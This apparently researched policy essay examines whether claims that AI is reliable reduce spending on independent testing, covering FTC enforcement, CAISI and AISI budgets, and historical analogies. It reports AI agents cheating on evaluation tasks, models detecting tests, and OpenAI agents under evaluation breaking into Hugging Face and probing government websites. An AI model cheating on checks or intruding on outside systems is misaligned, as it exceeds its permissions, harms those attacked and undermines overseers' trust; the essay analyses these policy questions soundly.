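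According to the FTC, Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 schools. In October 2022, one of them missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The FTC also objected to Evolv's claim that its scanners needed fewer staff than metal detectors and so cut labour costs by 70%. Evolv was marketing less human checking as a benefit, so a school that believed the claim had a direct financial reason to check less.

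American regulators still pursue such claims. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted 13 FTC cases since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI, and seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counted more than a dozen in 2025 alone, presumably by a broader definition. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still acts against companies that lie about it. This enforcement can increase testing. The FTC's final order against Workado forbids it to make claims about its detector's effectiveness without reliable evidence, so it has to pay for tests if it wants to advertise that effectiveness.

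### Do voluntary tests head off firmer rules?

Test results could also influence governments without misleading any customer. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' voluntary evaluations steer regulators towards letting the industry govern itself. They build on a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described how programmers could use code to avoid a law. Yew and Judge add that companies can use technology, including evaluations, to change which laws governments pass.

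The argument starts with the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these policies, the companies promise to add certain safeguards if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability. The policies can reassure people only if the evaluations are trustworthy, and the companies describe the evaluations in terms such as "science-backed".

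Yet companies also say that the science is too young for firm rules. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the "nascency" of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was discussing the Californian AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. OpenAI had told the American government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risk was "nascent" and that public effort should go into developing it. Academics and government institutes then work on improving the tests, sometimes with industry money. Yew and Judge argue that this work makes the voluntary system look more credible while the science stays too young for binding rules.

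The companies have a reasonable explanation for why the tests could be good enough to decide whether to release a dangerous model but not good enough for a law. They can replace a bad test in weeks, while a legislature may take years. Anthropic also stopped opposing the bill after California's legislature amended it, and Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Yew and Judge analyse documents to show what companies said and how it could serve their interests. They do not measure whether this changed any legislator's vote, and they do not argue that the evaluations are useless. They compare the arrangement, only as an analogy, to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

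Even if companies weaken support for binding rules by arguing that the science of testing is immature, the same argument could increase support for public testing. A government that accepts it has a good reason to spend more on testing, which is what OpenAI asked for. Surveys and experiments that measure only support for regulation would miss this effect.

Yew and Judge worry that public testing bodies will end up persuading people that the companies' own system is adequate. They note that Britain's AISI often keeps its findings private, citing security and intellectual property. If their fear came true, a testing budget could grow while the public learned very little from the tests.

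### Investors who trusted the top grade

Mortgage bonds provide better evidence on whether a good grade discourages people from checking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

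In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), the economist Manuel Adelino tested whether investors in loan-backed securities did their own checking. An investor who studies the loans behind a security and finds them weak will demand a higher yield than its rating suggests. If many investors do this, securities with high yields for their rating should do worse later. Adelino found this pattern for securities rated below triple-A, so their buyers seem to have known things the ratings left out. For triple-A securities, which made up about 90% of the market by value, the initial yield did not predict later performance.

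This is close to what the hypothesis about AI predicts, since signs of independent checking disappeared among the top-rated securities. But trust in the rating is only one possible reason. Holders of lower-rated securities took the first losses when borrowers stopped paying, so information was more valuable to them. Some cautious investors may have chosen triple-A securities because they didn't want to study mortgages. Regulators also let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, which made them attractive whether or not buyers trusted the rating. And some triple-A buyers may have checked and found nothing.

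AI evaluations have no comparable legal status, so a good score doesn't yet excuse a buyer from holding reserves or doing its own checks. If a law let buyers rely on a passing score instead, they would have a reason to stop checking even if they doubted the test.

Privacy seals show what can happen when certification is too easy. Websites displayed them to assure visitors that they would treat personal data properly. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared sites that had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, with sites that did not. Using a security company's data, Edelman classed 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. He attributed this to TRUSTe's lax standards, which let bad sites get a seal, and argued that those sites had the most to gain from one.

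Visitors who skipped other checks because of the seal would therefore have skipped them on the riskier sites. Edelman's study shows that the seal was a bad substitute for checking, but he did not measure whether visitors used it as one. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe itself had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual reviews it advertised.

The same selection could happen with AI if companies with the worst products were the most eager to buy an easy certificate. A hard test would discourage them because they would expect to fail it.

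### Claims that attract testers

A bold claim can make people who aren't customers more interested in testing a product, because disproving "hallucination-free" makes a more interesting paper than confirming "usually helpful." Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools because companies were advertising them as a solution to hallucinations. After Evolv refused to let the research firm IPVM test its scanners, IPVM obtained the private report on the company through a freedom of information request.

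Nobody knows how often this happens, because only claims that somebody investigates leave behind a study or a court case. Even if only three or four corrections are well known, thousands of other claims could have gone unchecked.

Publishing detailed results also makes it easier for outsiders to find gaps, even when the company publishes them to reassure people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 disclosed AISI's unfinished test of the model's safeguards, and Transformer used this to argue that government testers needed better access to models. Here the company's disclosure supported the case for more testing, though it might not have if AISI had found nothing.

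Public comparisons can also make companies compete on safety. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
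| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These results partly support OpenAI's marketing, since a later version of Astra cheated less than any other model on the tracker. They also show that buyers can learn little about a particular product from a company's general reputation. Google's two models differ almost as much as the best and worst in the table, so a buyer who had heard only that Google takes safety seriously would not know whether they were getting the better or the worse one.

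Gray Swan has run security competitions that AI companies sponsored, so it isn't fully independent of them, though it does not make the models. Its tracker covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Companies that want a better rank could train their models to stop cheating in general, or only in situations that resemble the tests. They might also move money from less visible problems to cheating. Economists have long known that people who are judged on one measurable task tend to neglect others.

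The tracker could increase testing if low-ranked companies commission more of it or their customers insist on it. It could reduce testing if customers of high-ranked companies rely on the free public score instead of running their own trials. Comparing customers' spending on testing before and after a model's score appears would help show which effect is larger, but the tracker has only just launched.

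## How much do governments spend on testing AI, and why?

Since 2024, Congress has given CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, about $10 million a year. AISI, its British counterpart, gets roughly eight times as much. American officials cite tight budgets, national security and competition with China to explain their decisions about testing. They rarely, if ever, argue in public that AI is already reliable or that its makers test it well enough. Claims of reliability may still have helped keep CAISI's budget low, but the evidence for other causes is stronger.

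### The American budget

For 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST, the measurement institute that houses the centre, to spend at least $55 million on AI research but capped the amount for the centre, which tests the most advanced models, at $10 million.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years. The first of those sums dates from Joe Biden's presidency. The appropriation stayed the same even though Donald Trump's administration then shifted the centre's mission towards national security and foreign competition, and AI models became far more capable.

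The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government computing projects. The appropriation plus half of the loan comes to $15 million for 2026. Even if Congress repeats the appropriation in 2027, the centre will have a third less money than in 2026 unless something replaces the loan.

The funding the centre needs depends on what it is supposed to do. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) listed the jobs the administration had assigned to it, such as building tests for biological and cyber risks and comparing American models with Chinese ones, and estimated how many people each job would take. By its estimate, doing all of them would cost at least $84 million a year, and a minimal centre that ran only basic evaluations would cost $26 million.

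IFP prices each employee at about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover other internal costs. It adds 10% for overhead, then a further 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If S is the cost of staff,

budget = S × 1.1 × 1.18 ≈ 1.3 × S

The same formula gives a rough idea of how many people each of the sums now under discussion in Washington would support.

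| Annual sum | Where it comes from | People it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Bill approved by the House science committee in June 2026 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | 57 |
| $28 million | White House request for 2027 | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all assigned tasks | 185 |
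| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 220 |

IFP is an advocate as well as an analyst, and it consulted people at evaluation organisations, who would benefit from more public spending on their field. But its figure for a minimal centre is close to what the White House asked for, which suggests that its prices are realistic. Its estimate may be low because IFP expects a test to run for many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic when models can increasingly detect that they are being tested.

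Even $84 million would not pay for much testing of how rarely AI systems fail. In the earlier example, showing that one system fails less than once in 10,000 uses costs $1.5 million. At that price, the centre's whole appropriation would pay for six such tests.

### The bills for 2027

The White House wants to increase the centre's budget while cutting NIST's total funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows the centre's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 request. (IFP gives the request as $27 million.) The same request would cut NIST's total by 28%, excluding congressional earmarks.

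Congress hasn't agreed to this. The House bill gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026 (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*). The Senate version, released on 12 November, provides $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists no separate sum for the centre. The Senate stayed close to 2026 levels for most civilian research (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

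Neither bill had become law by the end of November. Agencies were running on a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expected it to last until February or March. Stopgaps normally continue existing funding levels, so the centre may not get any increase until well into 2027.

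A separate bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want to risk the bill's progress.

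Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a procedural reason for the low figure. A House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the centre. Obernolte also admitted that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, also contains the $100 million figure. The centre is one part of a much longer bill that would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats thought overriding state laws went too far, and Transformer judged in July that this provision had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. An argument over state powers therefore held up a large increase in funding for testing.

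### Britain, Europe and the Pentagon

Two comparisons of the American and British budgets use different American figures, but both put AISI's budget at between $80 million and $90 million a year. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer said that AISI had almost six times as much as the American centre. It was apparently counting the loan, which brings the American figure to $15 million and implies almost $90 million for AISI.

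IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That looks too high. American federal spending is about four times British public spending, so the equivalent of the budget for Britain's AISI would be nearer $350 million.

AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, a smaller gap than the one in funding. AISI presumably spends more per person on computing and outside research. Its testing also seems effective. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from the American centre. But the centre may have found weaknesses that the government kept secret, so published discoveries are an imperfect measure of how good its testing is.

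The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare with either because many of its more than 125 staff write guidance or promote the use of AI. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside organisations that could help it evaluate dangerous capabilities. The office tests models mainly because the EU's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. The Commission would have to do some of this work even if its officials believed every reliability claim.

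The largest recent cut to independent testing in the American government was at the Pentagon, though it was not mainly about AI. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons, including those that use AI, work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, or 30 times CAISI's appropriation. He could not abolish the office because Congress had created it in 1983 and written its core duties into law.

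Hegseth's memo described the functions he was cutting as redundant and non-essential. This is fairly close to saying that the armed services, which also test the weapons they buy, already test enough. But the services want those weapons, so their tests are less independent. Hegseth did not argue that the weapons were reliable, and the cut came during a wider drive to reduce Pentagon staff.

### How the centre lost influence in 2026

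In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre alongside his main job. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explaining why.

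On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. That month, the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its own findings.

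Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA had an important role but asked the administration to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that its published tests helped American researchers and warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. He didn't mention that such tests can also check what American companies say about their own models.

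Keeping some results secret makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model can break into a network would help attackers. But secrecy also makes the budget harder to interpret. If the NSA is now testing frontier models, its spending is hidden, and the government as a whole could be spending much more than $10 million. Those tests would do little to help the public decide whether to believe a company.

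The administration has also preferred voluntary arrangements. It prepared a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported the following month. In September, after alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News found in November that his administration still hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

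After meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that he had already ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". That order explains the centre's new name. By November, the White House had asked the centre for informal reports, and some critics worried that this would let politicians soften its findings. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

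The centre's lack of influence may help explain its small budget. The centre had apparently run its own tests only days before the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that those tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between the president's advisers. In the hospital example, a test was worth nothing to a buyer who would make the same decision whatever the result. A president who listens mainly to rival advisers has a similar reason not to pay for more tests.

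It could also work the other way, since an office with little money and no permanent director will struggle to influence anyone. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer found it has more influence across government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

### What reasons did officials give?

If claims that AI is reliable were an important cause of low spending, some official would probably have argued that AI was already safe enough or that companies were testing it adequately. Officials gave other reasons for the main decisions.

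| Decision | Stated or reported reason | Likely effect on public testing |
|---|---|---|
| White House requests $28 million for the centre | American dominance in AI, cyber and biological threats, Chinese models | Increase |
| House bill cuts NIST's laboratory programmes | Smaller agencies focused on their core missions | Decrease |
| Science committee keeps its bill at $20 million | Ceiling on what the bill could authorise | Limits an increase |
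| Administration stops the centre's publications | National security | Same tests, less public information |
| President asks companies to police themselves | Alarming reports about AI systems | Leaves more testing to companies |
| Hegseth cuts the Pentagon's test office | Redundant and non-essential work | Decrease |

President Trump's request that AI companies police themselves comes closest to the argument that makers can test their own products. But he made it because AI systems seemed to be getting out of control, which is the opposite of saying they are reliable. He seems to have trusted the companies to fix the problem, and he could do that without believing their current products work well.

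Several powerful people asked for more testing. At a House hearing on 22 July, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte told him it would probably need close to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment for that amount. That fits her earlier objection that California's AI safety bill lacked evidence, which better tests could help provide.

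OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is some evidence against the idea that companies use reliability claims to keep testers away, but OpenAI's advertising could still reassure a legislator who never reads its policy papers. The company may also want a federal tester because a good result from a government laboratory would help it sell models, and taxpayers would pay for most of the work.

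Other businesses also seem to see independent testing as a way to make reliability claims believable. In April, 26 organisations, including the software company Workday and a software trade association, signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked the House appropriations committee to increase funding for NIST and the centre. They argued, among other things, that measuring AI's limitations would build public trust in it.

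No official openly argued that AI was reliable enough, but this is only weak evidence about what officials thought. An official who believes that AI works well can spend money on something else without saying why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reliability claims influenced a particular official, and that an official who was influenced would say so in public only one time in five. Hearing nothing should then lower that chance to about 44%.

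Some of the government's other spending fits the hypothesis better. The science adviser faced questions about research cuts at the same July hearing. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reported on both the cuts and a $5 billion pledge, equal to 500 years of the centre's current appropriation. Officials who commit that much to using AI in research must expect it to work fairly well, but they may also think it needs more testing, as Kratsios evidently did.

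### Why has the budget stayed so low?

A general shortage of money is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the committee had to balance priorities with "limited resources", and the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* says it will make agencies smaller. But the $74 million gap between the centre's appropriation and IFP's $84 million is less than 0.1% of the $81.1 billion in the Senate bill.

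In 2026, Congress also put $405 million into NIST's main research account for projects that individual members had requested, about 40 times what it allowed the centre. Congress could have afforded more AI testing, but members gave higher priority to projects such as new laboratories in their own states.

Budget procedure explains more than the total amount of money does. Stopgap laws repeat old funding levels, the House rule limits increases, and the fight over state laws stalled the bill with the largest sum. These obstacles would slow any small, new agency that wanted to grow quickly. But they don't explain why Congress first chose $10 million or kept that figure in the full-year law for 2026.

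Distrust of regulation probably matters too, though it affects what the centre is allowed to do more than its budget. The centre cannot regulate anyone, and companies take part in its tests voluntarily, which may be why even opponents of AI regulation can support it. All the Republicans who voted on the committee's bill voted for it. The administration that asked to increase the centre's budget also removed its director and stopped its publications.

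Competition with China has mostly been an argument for spending more. It appears in the White House request, in Budd's letter and in the House majority's account of its bill. But money added for this reason may not pay for much verification of American companies' claims. If the centre spends the extra money finding flaws in DeepSeek's models, a hospital considering an American model will learn very little from that work.

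Difficulty hiring may limit spending even if Congress provides more money. Kratsios said people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and the government needed money to bring them in for temporary "tours of duty". IFP's estimate uses a salary near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, which is far below what a leading AI company pays a senior researcher. The House bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew the proposal because he didn't yet know the right number.

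The evidence is stronger for procedure, low political priority and the White House's wish for control as explanations for this spending than it is for reliability claims. Low priority is the weakest part of this conclusion, because a legislator who has heard for years that AI is accurate and well tested may give testing a low priority without knowing why. The centre's flat budget can't settle this, since it would look the same whether those claims had reassured legislators or legislators had never thought about the subject.

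According to IFP, the White House prepared its 2027 request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks. The larger proposals, for $84 million and $100 million, came after the releases. Both companies had told the public that their new models were more capable, and the timing weakly suggests that officials concluded the models needed more testing. Claims of capability may therefore raise testing budgets while claims of reliability lower them, even when a company makes both in the same announcement.

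Decisions inside the Commerce Department might reveal more than those in Congress about whether companies' claims affected funding for AI testing. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, so the department's leaders could have moved some of it to AI testing without a new law, although the words "up to" in Congress's instructions may have made them cautious. Their memos on how to divide the account would show whether anyone thought more testing was unnecessary, and whether they cited a company's claims as the reason.

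## Do visible failures make governments pay for checking?

A visible failure can undo years of reassurance. Spending on safety rose after the Challenger and Three Mile Island accidents, though it later fell again. Most failures don't raise spending even temporarily, because governments tend to pay for repairing damage rather than preventing it. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, American politicians proposed new powers over AI companies and new ways to sue them, but by the end of November Congress had not approved any new money for testing AI models.

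### Votes for relief but not for prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in about 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing in each election.

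An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote for the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and even at the top of the 95% confidence range, the same increase would have gained only about 0.1 points.

The federal government spent mostly on what won votes. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that suffered more damage got more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending, so ordinary disasters, even highly visible ones, did not make the government pay for prevention.

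Yet preparedness was a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved

$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

within four years, and about $15 over the life of the projects. The 95% confidence range for the first figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, so the exact return is very uncertain. It is also an average. If the government pays for the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less.

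The data suggest that voters are indifferent to prevention at least partly because they like receiving money, rather than because nobody sees a flood that didn't happen. Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, gained no votes, although it was hard to miss. AI testing has the same disadvantage, since it doesn't give voters money.

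Very large disasters can be an exception. In January 2005, experts called the weak levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control.

Such concern may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't account for all of it. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government planned levee improvements that were due to be finished by 1978, but they were still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

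Prevention may win votes if people can see it. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9% better in those places than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

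### Was the year 2000 money wasted?

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. According to Slate, the United States spent about $100 billion fixing this, around $9 billion of it federal money. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people then argued about whether the repairs had been necessary.

The quiet New Year was only weak evidence about whether the threat had been serious. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the threat was serious or that experts had exaggerated it. Suppose also that repairs had a 90% chance of preventing visible trouble from a serious threat, and that an exaggerated threat would have caused none anyway. After a quiet New Year, that person should lower their estimate of the chance that the threat was serious from 50% to about 47%. The change would be even smaller if the repairs were more effective.

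Comparing places that spent different amounts is more informative. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* reports the sceptics' point that Italy and Paraguay spent little and seemed to fare as well as the United States. But those countries may have depended less on computers, or used software that American companies had already repaired. Deseret News reported that Senator Bob Bennett, who led the Senate's committee on Y2K, said many people overseas had been too embarrassed to report their failures.

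*Y2K AFTERMATH*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged Congress's own spending favorably, concluding that "the level of effort was justified". It also acknowledged that the chips embedded in machinery had failed much less often than experts predicted, so some of the work on them may have been unnecessary.

In the House, the subcommittee chairman, Stephen Horn, argued that private spending proved Y2K work was needed, because company boards would never have permitted such waste. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) called this his "independent proof". The evidence was not very independent, because the boards had heard the same warnings as the government and risked lawsuits if they ignored them. The article also noted that the subcommittee didn't really know whether some of the federal money had been wasted, and probably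 would not investigate.

A successful AI testing body would face the same doubts. If it finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it before release, the public sees a model that works but no evidence of what the testing body's budget achieved. Publishing the flaws after companies fix them would help, which is another reason the order to stop CAISSI publishing matters.

### The response to the July 2026 break-in

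In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Two people from the non-profit evaluator METR and a contractor from another research group produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which came out on 26 August. Legislators had already begun to respond to the break-in by then.

| Date | Response | What it offered | Form |
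|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Power to order shutdowns | Bill |
| 23 July | Frontier Act | Audits and transparency reports for developers | Bill |
| 9 September | Californian rules for AI evaluators and auditors | Certification and registration of private testers | Law |
| 15 September | New push for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Federal testing programme | Bill |
| 21 September | AI Cyber Defense Act | $100 million to protect infrastructure | Bill |
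| 29 September | White House accord | Outside auditors for AI companies | Voluntary |
| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Documents on security incidents | Investigation |
| 16 November | California's case against OpenAI | Liability for the break-in | Lawsuit |

The quickest proposals were for new powers. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency. A company that ignored the order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An off switch limits the damage only after someone notices a problem.

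The Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on the same day, dealt more directly with checking. But *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they drew it from their earlier and broader Great American AI Act, so the break-in can't explain most of the Frontier Act's contents. The same is true of California's rules for evaluators and auditors, since legislators introduced both California bills in 2025.

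The break-in also increased the legal pressure on companies. California alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability can lead companies to test more without public spending, because they have more to lose from a defect they miss. It works less well for disasters that would cause more damage than the company could pay for.

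The strongest evidence linking the failures to public testing is a letter that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent to congressional leaders in September, seeking a vote on their 2025 bill to require the Energy Department to test advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as saying that recent attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The hypothesis predicts this response when a failure discredits a reassuring claim. But Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted the programme before the break-in, so the failure strengthened their argument without changing their position. Even if their bill passed, Congress would still have to fund the testing.

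Another September proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

The one large sum in the table would pay for using AI models, not for checking them. Starks (2026) reports in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* that the AI Cyber Defense Act would give operators of water systems and other infrastructure free access to frontier AI models to find weaknesses in their own networks. Representative Josh Gottheimer sponsored the bill in response to cyberattacks on water facilities. It would authorise an average of $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031, twice CAISSI's appropriation, but Congress would have to provide the money separately.

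Private companies moved faster than governments. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The accord that leading companies signed with Trump on 29 September also committed them to independent external auditors and a committee to review the findings, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the companies keep these promises, they could end up paying for a good deal of checking.

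Governments did pay for one kind of verification, investigating past failures. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. The new Super Intelligence Force also promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Existing staff can begin this sort of work without waiting for Congress, while a larger testing laboratory needs an appropriation. The pattern resembles disaster spending, although an investigation, unlike a relief payment, can help prevent the next failure.

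### How long did attention last?

Two months after the break-in, no AI bill had enough support to pass Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell called for independent testing, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." The House then left for a six-week recess that would end after the November elections. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

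*US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll from those elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But that question combined two subjects, and a CBS exit poll found that substantial majorities opposed having a data centre built in their community. Some of the 56% may therefore have been thinking about local data centres rather than rogue AI agents.

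These polls can't show how much the break-in changed opinion, because they didn't repeat a question asked before it. The AI Policy Institute had already found 71% support for mandatory safety tests in June. With support that high, a failure has more room to change how much voters care about testing than whether they favour it, and a budget depends more on how much they care.

Interest lasted at least into December, almost five months after the break-in. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a long list of investigations promised by incoming committee chairs, including some into AI companies. But the break-in alone did not sustain this interest. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed more cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems, and some of OpenAI's involved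 American and Australian government websites. The next ordinary appropriations bills will be a better test of whether governments will pay for checking, especially if there have been no new incidents for a while.

### Do companies' own warnings have the opposite effect?

If reassurance makes testing look less valuable, a company's warning that its model is dangerous should do the opposite. September's warnings seemed to help existing bills. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, saying AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. On 23 September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The warnings came in the same few weeks as the new incidents, so nobody can say which had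 more influence.

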